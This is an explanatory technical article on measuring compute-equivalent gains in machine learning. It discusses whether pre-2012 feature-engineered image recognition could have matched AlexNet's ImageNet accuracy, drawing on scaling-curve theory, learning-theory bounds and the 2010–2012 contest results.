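# Compute-equivalent gains when an older AI method cannot reach the newer method's accuracy

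## Image recognition around 2012 and how compute multipliers are measured

The compute-equivalent gain measures an improvement in machine-learning methods by how much computation it saves. If an older method needs five times as much computation as a newer one to reach the same performance, the gain is 5. Researchers count training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers. They use compute-equivalent gains to compare improvements that otherwise share no unit, and to forecast how much computation future systems will need.

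The ratio assumes that the older method can reach the performance in question. Image recognition around 2012 is a well-known case where this assumption is in doubt. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet beat every earlier system by a wide margin, and it worked differently from them.

### ImageNet and its two scores

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Paid online workers had checked each candidate photograph against the definition of its category.

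Most research uses a smaller, fixed subset from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010. The 2012 version has 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 training images, plus 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organizers kept private. Some categories are hard to tell apart, since 120 of the 1,000 are dog breeds.

A system ranks the 1,000 labels for each test image. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which its first choice is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its first five choices, a more forgiving score that suits photographs with several objects but only one official label. Papers often give the error instead, so a top-5 error of 17.0% is a top-5 accuracy of 83.0%. Random guessing would have a top-5 error of 99.5%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a top-5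 error of about 5% for a trained human and 2.25% for the 2017 winner. The organizers retired the classification contest after 2017.

### Features that people designed

Before AlexNet, the strongest systems on this task were feature-engineered. People designed the features (the numbers that describe an image), and the system learned little more than a final classifier from the labels.

1. Local descriptors. The program samples thousands of small overlapping patches from the image and turns each into a short list of numbers. The most popular recipe was SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform). It divides a patch into a 4 × 4 grid of cells and records, for each cell, how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers.
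2. Encoding. The program compares each descriptor with a codebook of typical descriptors, which a clustering algorithm has extracted from training images without looking at their labels. The simplest encoding just notes the nearest codebook entry. A Fisher vector keeps more: it models the descriptors as a mixture of K bell-shaped clusters and records how the image's descriptors deviate from each cluster's mean and spread. Descriptors of D numbers then yield 2 × K × D numbers, or 32,768 for K = 256 and D = 64.
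3. Pooling. The program averages the codes (or takes their maximum) over the whole image, and often over a few large regions of it as well. Every image ends up as one vector of the same length, at the price of most of the information about where things were.
4. Linear classifier. For each category the system learns one weight per entry of the vector. The weighted sum is the category's score, and the five highest scores are the five guesses.

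Only the last step uses the labels. It learns about 33 million weights from them, given 1,000 categories and the 32,768-entry vector above, but those weights are applied to a description of the image that was computed without the labels. If SIFT and the pooling step discard the details that distinguish two breeds of terrier, no setting of the weights can recover them.

### Features learned from pixels

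AlexNet is a convolutional neural network, which passes an image through a stack of layers. In the convolutional layers, small filters slide across the whole image and apply the same weights at every position. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 60 million weights in total. Its input was the raw colour values of the pixels, minus their average. Training used the image labels to adjust every layer. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the error depends on each weight, and the training procedure then changes each weight slightly to reduce the error.

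After training, many of the 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer responded to edges of a particular orientation and spacing, and others to blobs of colour. The edge filters capture roughly the kind of information that SIFT records by design. The two methods differ more in the later stages, where the older pipeline had a fixed encoding and AlexNet had further learned features. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any one of the middle layers lowered top-1 accuracy by about 2 percentage points. AlexNet learned far more from data than the older pipeline did, but people still designed a good deal of it, including the layout of the layers and the assumption that a useful filter is useful everywhere in the image.

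In the prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recalled that most vision researchers of the time thought a vision system needed careful design by hand. They added that hand-engineered methods "do not scale as well" as general learning procedures. That is a claim about how the older method would have responded to more computation and data, but it comes from researchers whose own method won, and they gave no measurement to support it.

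AlexNet trained for five to six days on two consumer graphics cards, making about 90 passes (epochs) through the training images. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an inventory of the computation behind well-known AI results, turns this into a FLOP count by multiplying 1.2 million images by 90 epochs by 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image. It then multiplies by 2, because a multiply-add is two operations, a convention that Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* also follows. Finally, it multiplies by 3 because, as Epoch AI explains, working out how to change the weights takes about twice as much computation as running the image through the network, and training requires both. OpenAI's total is 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP (the rounded inputs give 4.9 × 10^17). A separate estimate from the speed of the graphics cards and the length of the training run gives 5.0 × 10^17. The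 two estimates agree more closely than the factor of 2 to 3 that OpenAI aimed for.

### Turning an improvement into a ratio of compute

A method's scaling curve plots the best performance it reaches against training compute. The compute-equivalent gain compares two such curves. Davidson, Denain and colleagues defined it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) for techniques that improve a language model after its main training, but the definition also applies to other improvements. Researchers train one model without the improvement, using compute C as efficiently as possible, and another with the improvement and the same C. They then estimate C', the compute that a model without the improvement would need to match the second model's higher performance, p*. The gain is C'/C.

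Written for any performance level p, with each C standing for the least compute that a method needs to get there, this is

$$\text{CEG}(p) = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(p)}{C_{\text{new}}(p)}$$

The gain can differ from one level p to the next. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats it as a function f(C), where training with the newer algorithm on compute C/f(C) matches the older algorithm on compute C. If the older algorithm needs 10^20 FLOP for some result and the newer one needs 10^19, then f(10^20) = 10, but f may be 3 or 30 at another scale. A single multiplier is the value of f at one scale, and it applies at every scale only if the newer method always saves the same proportion of compute.

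Compute multipliers can also be measured in two directions. Davidson and colleagues use a forward multiplier, which is how much more compute the older method needs to match the newer method's result. A backward multiplier is how much less compute the newer method needs to match the older method's result. The forward multiplier is harder to measure because somebody has to scale up the older method until it catches up. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so they often settled for a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a language model trained to use tools such as a calculator, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20, by an unknown amount.

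### The 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the backward direction for image recognition. They fixed performance at AlexNet's level and measured how much training compute later networks needed to match it.

Hernandez and Brown first retrained AlexNet from public code and got 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, which is what they mean by "AlexNet-level accuracy." The scores originally reported for AlexNet were higher. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported 83.0% for one network on the 2010 test images, but they averaged predictions over ten crops of each image, while Hernandez and Brown used a single central crop. The entry that won the 2012 contest averaged seven networks and scored 84.7%.

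Hernandez and Brown then took fifteen later networks, mostly from public code with little tuning, and noted the epoch at which each one first matched their AlexNet. The compute follows from

$$\text{training compute} = \text{FLOP per image} \times \text{images per epoch} \times \text{epochs}$$

For AlexNet this is 0.77 × 10^9 FLOP times 1.28 × 10^6 images times 90 epochs, or about 8.9 × 10^16. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, needed 0.39 × 10^9 FLOP per image and only 4 epochs, or about 2.0 × 10^15. The ratio is 44. (The AlexNet product is well below the 4.7 × 10^17 above because the per-image figures appear to count each multiply-add once and to leave out the learning step. Both networks get the same treatment, so the ratio stands.)

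The networks that held the record for lowest compute, with dates from the summary that OpenAI published, were these:

| Network | Date | Epochs to reach 79.1% | Billion FLOP per image | Fall in epochs | Fall in FLOP per epoch | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
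| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The factor of 44 comes from 22 times fewer epochs multiplied by 2 times fewer FLOP per epoch. The record holders reduced compute in different ways. GoogLeNet used over twice as much compute per image as AlexNet but needed to train on each image only 8 times, whereas ShuffleNet's reduction came mostly from using very little compute per image. A better network doesn't always need less compute to reach this level. VGG-11 ended up well above AlexNet in accuracy, yet it needed 38% more compute to reach 79.1%.

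Hernandez and Brown summarized the series as a halving of the required compute every 16 months. They calculated that Moore's law made hardware about 11 times more efficient over the same seven years.

The figure of 44 depends on how the gain was measured. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if training had stopped there, the calculation would have given 30 instead. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for lowering the later networks' learning rate during training, which alone often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. Other choices lowered the figure, since researchers had tuned the later networks for final accuracy, not for passing 79.1% quickly.

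The measured pace can also depend on the target accuracy. Hernandez and Brown repeated the exercise at 92.9%, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50, and were surprised to find nearly the same pace, with the compute needed halving every 17 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the pace measured this way could vary by about a factor of ten between an easy target and a hard one. Using a statistical model of many published systems, they estimated a halving every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. The 44-fold figure is best read as a measurement at one level of accuracy, for a period that ended in 2019.

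### No starting value before AlexNet

The table begins in June 2012 because no earlier system had reached 79.1% accuracy. A row for 2010 or 2011 would require the number of FLOP that a feature-engineered system needed to reach that level. The backward measurement avoids this problem for the later networks in the series, because each of them passed AlexNet's score. Measuring AlexNet's own advance at 79.1% requires the forward measurement, in which the older method has to reach the newer method's accuracy.

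Hernandez and Brown believed that AlexNet itself represented significant progress in compute efficiency, but they left it out as "less tractable" and warned that the 44-fold figure might therefore strongly underestimate progress in image classification over the period. They also suggested that new capabilities might represent a gain of 100 times or more, but they argued this by analogy with other problems, such as playing Go, and did not measure it for AlexNet.

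They also described how another field handles the gap, using a benchmark that tracked commercial solvers over 21 years on 1,892 optimization problems. Each solver was allowed 30,000 seconds per problem, and when an old solver failed to finish, the benchmark recorded its time as 30,000 seconds. This gives every problem a starting value, but it understates the time for unfinished problems, which might have taken the old solver a day or a century.

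For image recognition, Hernandez and Brown recommended fitting a scaling curve to the older method and extrapolating it to the target accuracy. They defined scaling up as adding compute, the extra parameters and data that go with it, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". In a feature-engineered pipeline, this would mean a larger codebook, more types of descriptor, denser sampling of patches and more labeled images for the classifier. The extrapolation gives a finite compute estimate only if the curve reaches 79.1%.

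## What theory says when one method stops improving

A curve fitted to the older method could miss 79.1% because it levels off below that target, or because it rises so slowly that reaching the target would take an impractical amount of compute. A ceiling is a level that the method cannot pass with any amount of compute, under stated conditions such as a fixed dataset. A plateau is a flattening observed over the range of compute tried, and within that range it can look exactly like a ceiling.

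### Three ways for two curves to differ

Researchers often describe a scaling curve with three numbers. If e is the error rate and C is training compute, then

$$e(C) = E + A \cdot C^{-a}$$

E is the error that remains however much compute the method gets, so a floor on the error is a ceiling on the accuracy. A is the gap above that floor at C = 1, and the exponent a sets how fast the gap closes. Solving for compute gives

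$$C(e) = \left(\frac{A}{e - E}\right)^{1/a} \quad \text{for } e > E$$

No finite amount of compute reaches an error of E or below. The compute-equivalent gain at error e is the older method's C(e) divided by the newer method's.

If the two methods share E and a and differ only in A, the term e − E cancels and the gain is (A_old/A_new)^(1/a) at every level of error, so a single multiplier describes it completely. The two curves are parallel on a graph with logarithmic axes and the shared floor E subtracted. If a is 0.2 and the older method's A is twice as large, the gain is 2^5 = 32.

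If the methods share E but the older one has a smaller exponent, the gain becomes

$$\text{CEG}(e) = K \cdot (e - E)^{-(1/a_{\text{old}} - 1/a_{\text{new}})}$$

where K is a constant. The gain grows as the target gets harder, and it has no upper limit. But it is finite at every level of error that the newer method can reach, because the older method gets there eventually. (Experiments on two designs of language model, LSTMs and Transformers, point to a difference of this kind.)

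The multiplier ceases to exist only if the older method has a higher E than the newer one. As the target approaches E_old, the compute the older method needs grows without bound. At or below E_old, no amount of compute is enough, although the newer method may still be improving.

This example uses invented numbers and measures compute, C, in units of AlexNet's training run. The newer method's error is 0.05 + 0.10·C^(−0.2), and the older method's is 0.20 + 0.06·C^(−0.2). The exponents are equal, but the floors and the gaps above them at C = 1 differ. At C = 1 the newer method's error is 15%, close to AlexNet's contest error of 15.3%.

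| Target error | Compute, newer method | Compute, older method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.078 | about 8 |
| 0.26 | 0.024 | 1 | 41 |
| 0.22 | 0.070 | 243 | 3,450 |
| 0.21 | 0.095 | 7,776 | 81,500 |
| 0.15 | 1 | no solution | undefined |

Moving the target from 0.30 to 0.22 multiplies the gain by about 450, although neither method has changed. A researcher who reports a single gain for the newer method could accurately report either 8 or 3,450, depending on the target.

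*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) function, f(C), so that the two algorithms have to match only for values of C in the function's domain, which allows the gain to be undefined elsewhere. If an algorithm plateaus, the paper notes, the function may be undefined at some performance thresholds, which informally means that the older algorithm would need "infinite" compute.

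As a function of the older method's compute C, f is defined for every C in the invented example, because the newer method can match any error the older one achieves. The older method's error approaches 0.20 but never reaches it, and the newer method needs only 0.13 AlexNets of compute to reach 0.20, so f is roughly C/0.13 for large C. But f can't be evaluated at AlexNet's result, because the older method can't match that result with any amount of compute.

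### "Never" and "millions of times as much"

Another invented curve for the older method, 0.05 + 0.21·C^(−0.05), improves slowly because its exponent is very small. It has the same floor as the newer method's curve, so it can reach every target that the newer method can.

| Compute (AlexNet = 1) | Error on the ceiling curve | Error on the slow curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.295 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
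| 10 | 0.238 | 0.237 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.217 |
| 1,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| 10,000 | 0.210 | 0.183 |

The two curves stay within one percentage point of each other from C = 0.1 to C = 100. But the ceiling curve never reaches 0.15, while the slow curve reaches it at (0.21/0.10)^20, or about 2.8 million, times AlexNet's compute.

On 100,000 test images, the sampling error at this level is only about 0.14 percentage points, so a gap of nearly one point between the two curves would be visible to someone who knew both exactly. But nobody does, because E, A and a all have to be estimated from the same few training runs, and each run's score depends on tuning and on details of the test. AlexNet's scores, for example, range from 79.1% to 84.7%.

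A longer range of compute would help tell the two curves apart. The slow curve falls below 0.20 at about 840 times AlexNet's compute, and the ceiling curve never does. A single run a thousand times as large as AlexNet's would have taken the same two graphics cards around 15 years. Over the range of compute available to a research group of the time, ordinary data cannot show whether the older method would never reach the newer method's accuracy or would reach it with millions of times as much compute.

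Even if the older method has no ceiling, the 2.8 million figure is unreliable because it is so sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 0.06 instead of 0.05, the slow curve reaches 0.15 at about 235,000 AlexNets, and with 0.04 it takes about 114 million. Both variants stay within 1.5 points of the ceiling curve from C = 0.1 to C = 100.

Real fits have the same weakness. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a total gain of 3,360 in language models between 2012 and 2023, and the estimate depends on the gap between two fitted exponents. Changing that gap by 25% in either direction gives estimates from 485 to 35,860, even when the curve is kept matched at 10^16 FLOP to the measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. The floor is also uncertain. Two teams that fitted curves to the same language-model training runs got floors of 1.69 and 1.8.

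### What unlimited data guarantees

With so little data, statistical fitting can't show whether the older method has a ceiling, but learning theory can explain what could cause one.

Part of E comes from the task, not the method. No classifier can always guess which of several objects in a photograph the official label names. In language modelling, the corresponding floor is the unpredictability of the text itself, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* says should be the same for all models on a given dataset. The paper therefore uses a single floor of 1.9 for all its models, after separate fits gave each a value close to that. If every method's E consisted only of this shared part, all methods would have the same ceiling and the gain would always be finite. The gain can be undefined only if the older method has some extra error of its own that compute cannot remove.

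Some methods older than AlexNet provably have no such extra error, given unlimited data. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores all the labelled images and gives a new image the most common labels among the k stored images most similar to it. If the number of stored images N and k both grow without limit, but k grows slowly enough that k/N shrinks to zero, the k neighbours become nearly identical to the new image. Because the number of neighbours also keeps rising, the shares of their labels approach the true probability of each label for an image like that. No classifier can do better than picking the most likely labels, so the method's error approaches the lowest possible, whatever the true relationship between images and labels. Statisticians call this property universal consistency.

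Kernel methods can also have this property. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two inputs, and the prediction for a new image is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. If the kernel is universal, these sums can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The error then approaches the best possible as the training data grows, given a suitable safeguard against overfitting.

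The catch is how much data this takes. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, give the classical figure. Estimating a function of d inputs to within an error ε takes roughly

$$\varepsilon^{-(2 + d/\alpha)}$$

samples, where α measures how smooth the function is, and suitable kernel methods achieve this rate. Halving the error therefore multiplies the data by 2^(2 + d/α). With 10 inputs and α = 2 that is a factor of 128. With the 784 pixels of a small 28 × 28 image it is 2^394, or about 4 × 10^118.

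The last number is finite but practically meaningless, and it is probably far too pessimistic for photographs. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that bounds of this type describe the hardest function in a broad class and need not apply to any particular function. Still, the bounds show that a guarantee of eventual success is worth very little by itself.

### Where a ceiling can come from

The guarantee also no longer holds once N, the number of training examples, stops growing. For example, standard kernel regression finds its weights by solving one linear equation per training example, and solving N such equations directly takes about N³/3 operations. For ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images, that is about 7 × 10^17 operations, roughly one and a half times OpenAI's estimate of AlexNet's training compute. After that, more compute could be used to try other kernels, but there is nothing left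 to calculate for this kernel and dataset. So a method with no accuracy ceiling in theory can have one in practice at about AlexNet's scale because there is no more labeled data.

A fixed set of features limits accuracy in a different way. A linear classifier on a 32,768-number description of the image has a best possible setting of its weights. More labelled images bring the learned weights closer to that setting, but the error usually levels off above the lowest possible error. Replacing the linear classifier with nearest neighbours removes only some of this excess error. The nearest-neighbour guarantee then applies to the best possible guess from the description, which is worse than the best possible guess from the pixels if the description has lost relevant details.

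Whether the pre-2012 pipeline had a ceiling depends on which parts of it are allowed to grow. A larger codebook distinguishes more kinds of patch, and dividing the image into more regions preserves more of the layout. If the codebook, the number of regions and the labelled data can all grow, the pipeline might have no ceiling. But a pipeline that describes patches only by changes in brightness never recovers colour, however large its codebook. "Feature-engineered image recognition" covers both kinds of pipeline, so a claim that it levels off is incomplete unless it specifies what was held fixed.

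### The price of fixed features

Adding more fixed features may avoid a ceiling, but progress can still be very slow. Barron (1993) compared this approach with learning the features in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*. Both methods approximate a target function of d inputs with a weighted sum of n simple pieces. A neural network with one hidden layer adjusts both the pieces and their weights, while a fixed expansion uses pieces chosen in advance and adjusts only the weights, as in the last step of the feature-engineered pipeline.

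Barron considered target functions that do not oscillate too much. His measure of oscillation is

$$C_f = \int |\omega| \, |\hat f(\omega)| \, d\omega$$

where |f̂(ω)| is the strength of frequency ω in the function f, so high frequencies count for more. For any function with a finite C_f, some network with n adjustable pieces has a squared error of at most (2rC_f)²/n, averaged over inputs within a distance r of the origin. With n fixed pieces, the worst-case squared error over all functions up to a given C_f cannot be smaller than the order of (1/n)^(2/d), however cleverly somebody chose the pieces.

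To cut the error bound by a factor of 10, the network needs 10 times as many pieces. The fixed expansion needs at least 10^(d/2) times as many in the worst case, which is 100,000 for 10 inputs and 10^50 for 100 inputs. It needs so many because a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many unrelated waves of the same frequency, each running in a different direction. A fixed set that omits some of these waves will approximate certain functions badly, whereas training can point an adjustable piece in whatever direction the target function requires.

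The two methods differ in slope, with an exponent of 1 for learned features and at best 2/d for fixed ones. For an image, 2/d is tiny but not zero, so the theorem does not rule out fixed features eventually reaching the same accuracy.

These numbers don't apply directly to SIFT and AlexNet. The lower bound holds for the worst function in the class, whereas SIFT was designed for real photographs. C_f can itself grow exponentially with the number of inputs, in which case the network needs exponentially many pieces too. The theorem also doesn't give a compute multiplier, because n counts pieces, not FLOP. Barron noted that no algorithm was known that provably finds good settings in time polynomial in d. In his words, he had avoided the curse of dimensionality in accuracy "but not in terms of computational complexity".

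Learned features don't escape the limits of a fixed dataset either. Barron, in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, showed that with N observations and the best choice of n, the bound on the network's expected squared error is of the order of

$$C_f \sqrt{\frac{d}{N} \log N}$$

Adding pieces reduces the approximation error but makes the weights harder to estimate, so the bound gets worse past the best number of pieces, n. Halving the bound takes somewhat more than four times the data, and extra compute can't substitute for that data. Since this is an upper bound, it doesn't prove that the network stalls. But a comparison is lopsided if the newer method gets more data as it scales while the older one keeps the original training set.

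### Flat stretches that come to an end

Barron's comparison concerns worst cases. Later work tracks the error for individual target functions and includes perhaps the most useful warning for anyone looking at a plateau.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, studied the random features model, a two-layer network whose first layer is set at random. Only the final weights are learned, as in the feature-engineered pipeline, but the features are random instead of designed. For a fixed number of inputs d, the model can approximate any reasonable function if the number of features N grows without limit, so in that sense it has no ceiling.

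But its error falls in steps as N grows. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that, for large d and unlimited data, a model with N well above d^ℓ and well below d^(ℓ+1) does about as well as the best polynomial of degree ℓ. The error therefore drops when N is around d, again around d², and again around d³, and is nearly flat in between.

In a simulation with up to 100 inputs, the target was the sum of the squares of half the inputs minus the sum of the squares of the other half. The random features model did no better than a predictor that always gives the same answer. The theorem explains this result, because a model with far fewer than d² features can fit only the linear part of a function, and this function has no linear part.

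With 100 inputs, the flat stretch runs very roughly from 100 features to 10,000, where the error drops again. A researcher who raised the number of features from 200 to 2,000 would see no improvement and might well report that the method had saturated. If the target also had a cubic part, the error would then stay flat from 10,000 features until around a million. Real tasks mix patterns of many degrees, which should blur the steps, and the theorem assumes inputs spread evenly over a sphere, which photographs are not. Even so, the example shows that a method can stop improving over a long range of feature counts when it provably has no ceiling.

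Error falls in the same steps when data are the limit. A kernel method that treats all directions alike needs about d^ℓ samples to learn a pattern of degree ℓ. When the target is a single artificial neuron, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs passed through a simple curve, gradient descent on a one-neuron network learns it from about d log d samples. For any sample size that is a polynomial in d, the kernel method's error stays above some positive level as d grows. This separation is stronger than Barron's in one respect, because it covers what training finds and not only which networks exist.

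If that were the whole story, kernels would be hopeless on images, and they aren't. Ghorbani and colleagues took up this puzzle in 2020. Their explanation is that the number that matters is often not d but a smaller effective dimension,

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \max(d_0, \; d/r^2)$$

Here d₀ is the number of directions that affect the label, and r measures how much more the inputs vary along those directions than along the rest. In the simulations, d was 1,024 and d₀ was 16. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, learning a cubic pattern takes on the order of 1,024³ samples, or about a billion. If they vary mostly along the 16 directions that matter, it takes on the order of 16³, or about 4,000. A trained network depends much less on this alignment because it can find the relevant directions itself.

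Most of the variation in a photograph lies in its coarse, low-frequency structure, and so does much of what determines its label. Ghorbani and colleagues tested the effect of this structure on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images in 10 classes. On the original images, a two-layer network, a random features model with the same number of parameters and several kernel methods all reached comparable accuracy. When the researchers added noise to the fine detail, so that the images varied more evenly in all directions, the accuracy of the random features model and the kernels fell rapidly, while the network lost much less. They also replaced the coarse structure of images in CIFAR-10, another small dataset, with noise, so that only the fine detail carried information about the label. A kernel derived from a convolutional network had been comparable to the network on the original images,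 but its accuracy fell much faster.

The gap between the same two methods can therefore be very small or very large, depending on the images. Telling 120 breeds of dog apart presumably depends on finer detail than telling shirts from shoes, which would favour learned features on ImageNet. This guess is plausible, but the theory does not quantify the advantage.

### Does brute force count as the older method?

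Hernandez and Brown had a more general reason to expect the compute requirement to be finite. They asked what it would take for an earlier system to match a breakthrough through scaling, using a thought experiment about DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari video games. They suggested that if researchers had simply made DQN bigger and set it to play Go, it could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute or more to reach the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat top professional players.

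In its extreme form, the argument starts from brute-force search, the method available for any problem far enough back in time. Algorithmic progress then consists of replacing brute force with methods whose compute requirements grow more slowly. Measured from that starting point, the progress that makes a capability possible is astronomically larger than the later savings in compute. On this view, AlexNet's predecessors would have needed an enormous but finite amount of compute to match it.

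The argument is sound for problems in which the older algorithm is correct but slow. Sorting a million items takes about 10^12 steps with a method whose running time grows as n² and about 2 × 10^7 with one whose running time grows as n log n. Both produce a sorted list, so the gain is about 50,000-fold. Go is similar, at least in principle. Each of the board's 361 points is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. Exhaustive search would eventually find perfect play because the rules determine who has won.

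The claim that brute force would succeed in finite time is weaker for image recognition than for Go, because no set of rules determines whether a photograph shows a Norfolk terrier. A search over image classifiers has to check its candidates against labelled examples, which compute doesn't create. AlexNet, for example, has 60 million weights. At 32 bits per weight there are about 10^(578 million) possible settings, so a search through all of them would be finite and would include AlexNet's trained weights. But it could judge each setting only by the labels of the training images. Some settings would fit those labels by memorizing them and then fail on new photographs, so the search would need a further rule for choosing between candidates.

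Brute-force search through the weights of a convolutional network also shouldn't count as the older method, because it is AlexNet with a terrible training algorithm. Scaling up a feature-engineered pipeline, in Hernandez and Brown's sense, produces a larger pipeline of the same type. The brute-force argument therefore gives a finite compute figure for a different method and doesn't show whether the feature-engineered curve reaches 79.1%. Hernandez and Brown were wary of such figures and wrote that an astronomical ratio may not have much meaning.

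Hernandez and Brown say they first thought of effective compute in terms of what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a large amount of compute, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe the answer. Under that looser definition, the older method is everything people knew at the time, including exhaustive search and convolutional networks trained by backpropagation, which researchers had been using on handwritten digits since the late 1980s. A strong team with plenty of hardware might have tried a convolutional network before exhaustive search, and the multiplier for AlexNet would then be finite and perhaps quite small.

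## What the ImageNet contests of 2010 to 2012 recorded

The ImageNet contests are the closest thing to a measured history of feature-engineered image recognition just before AlexNet. Eleven teams took part in 2010, four in 2011 and six in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues list every team's best top-5 error. The table gives the top two teams each year, counting only entries trained solely on the images the organizers supplied.

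| Year | Team | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC-UIUC (NEC Labs America, University of Illinois, Rutgers) | Two encodings of edge and texture descriptors, linear classifiers | 28.2% |
| 2010 | XRCE (Xerox Research Centre Europe) | Fisher vectors, linear classifiers | 33.6% |
| 2011 | XRCE | Larger, compressed Fisher vectors, linear classifiers | 25.8% |
| 2011 | UvA (Amsterdam and Trento) | Colour SIFT descriptors with a codebook, as described for its object-localization entry | 31.0% |
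| 2012 | SuperVision (Toronto) | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2012 | ISI (University of Tokyo) | Fisher vectors on four types of descriptor, linear classifiers | 26.2% |

SuperVision's better-known score of 15.3% comes from a separate entry that used extra training data from a larger release of the collection (ImageNet, 2012). The 16.4% entry averaged five networks trained only on the supplied images, so the fair margin over ISI is 9.8 percentage points, not 10.9. Chance in the choice of test images can't explain this margin, since Russakovsky and colleagues' 99.9% confidence intervals are 16.0% to 16.8% for SuperVision and 25.7% to 26.7% for ISI.

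According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one entered in 2012. The contests therefore produced three years of results for the older method and one year for deep learning.

### A plateau on a changing test

The best feature-engineered error was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012. The organizers changed some of the 1,000 categories before each of the later contests, but Russakovsky and colleagues consider the years comparable because the dataset stayed the same size. That is reasonable for a fall of ten points, but much less so for a change of about half a point, like the one from 2011 to 2012 that makes the method look as if it had stopped improving.

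The 2012 categories appear to have been harder. XRCE's error rose from 25.8% in 2011 to 27.1% in 2012, although the team reported that its new training recipe had improved validation results by about 2%. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported a similar difference for a single AlexNet network, with 17.0% error on the 2010 test images and 18.2% on the 2012 validation images. If the test became one to three points harder, feature-engineered systems probably improved slightly in 2012 instead of getting slightly worse.

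The 2010 test images allow a cleaner comparison, because three well-documented systems were tested on them. *Large-scale Image Classification* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2011) describes the NEC-UIUC system, which had an error of 28.2%. After the contest, the XRCE researchers Sánchez and Perronnin reached 25.7%, as reported in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared AlexNet's 17.0% with these two results. On this fixed test, the older method cut the error by 2.5 points in about a year, and AlexNet cut it by another 8.7.

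### Larger systems were still better

Sánchez and Perronnin also reported errors for smaller versions of their system, which give a rough idea of how its error changed with scale. All these errors are for the 1,000 categories of the 2010 contest.

| Version | Numbers per image | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 clusters, about 1,000 patches per image | 2,048 | 67.3% |
| 256 clusters | 32,768 | 53.8% |
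| 256 clusters, 8 image regions | 262,144 | 43.9% |
| 1,024 clusters, 4 regions, about 10,000 patches, longer training | about 524,000 | 32.1% |
| The same, plus a second system for colour descriptors | about 2 × 524,000 | 25.7% |

The error fell by at least six points at every step, and the researchers tested nothing beyond the last one. The results show no flattening, but they don't form a proper scaling curve, because several things changed at once and the researchers did not report the compute for each version. They also found that longer descriptions helped more with more training data, so a small experiment would have underestimated the value of a large system.

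Error also fell with more numbers per image in XRCE's two 2012 entries, from 33.4% with about 64,000 to 27.1% with about a million.

Other 2012 entries look more like a plateau. Oxford's VGG team had an error rate of 27.3% with Fisher vectors alone and 27.0% with its best mixture, which added object detectors and further classifiers. ISI, VGG and XRCE finished within one point of each other. All three used Fisher vectors and linear classifiers, and the two that stated the size of their descriptions used between about 270,000 and a million numbers per image, so one would expect similar scores whether they were approaching the same limit or larger systems would have done better.

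### How much compute the older systems used

The contest results don't include training compute, but two of the papers describe their hardware and running times well enough for a rough estimate.

Sánchez and Perronnin needed 3.5 days for each of their two types of descriptor, or 7 days in total, on one machine with two four-core processors. They don't give the clock speed, so the estimate assumes 2.5 billion cycles per second. A core of that generation could do at most 8 single-precision operations per cycle. The most the machine could have done is

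$$8 \text{ cores} \times 2.5 \times 10^9 \times 8 \times 604{,}800 \text{ seconds} \approx 1 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP}$$

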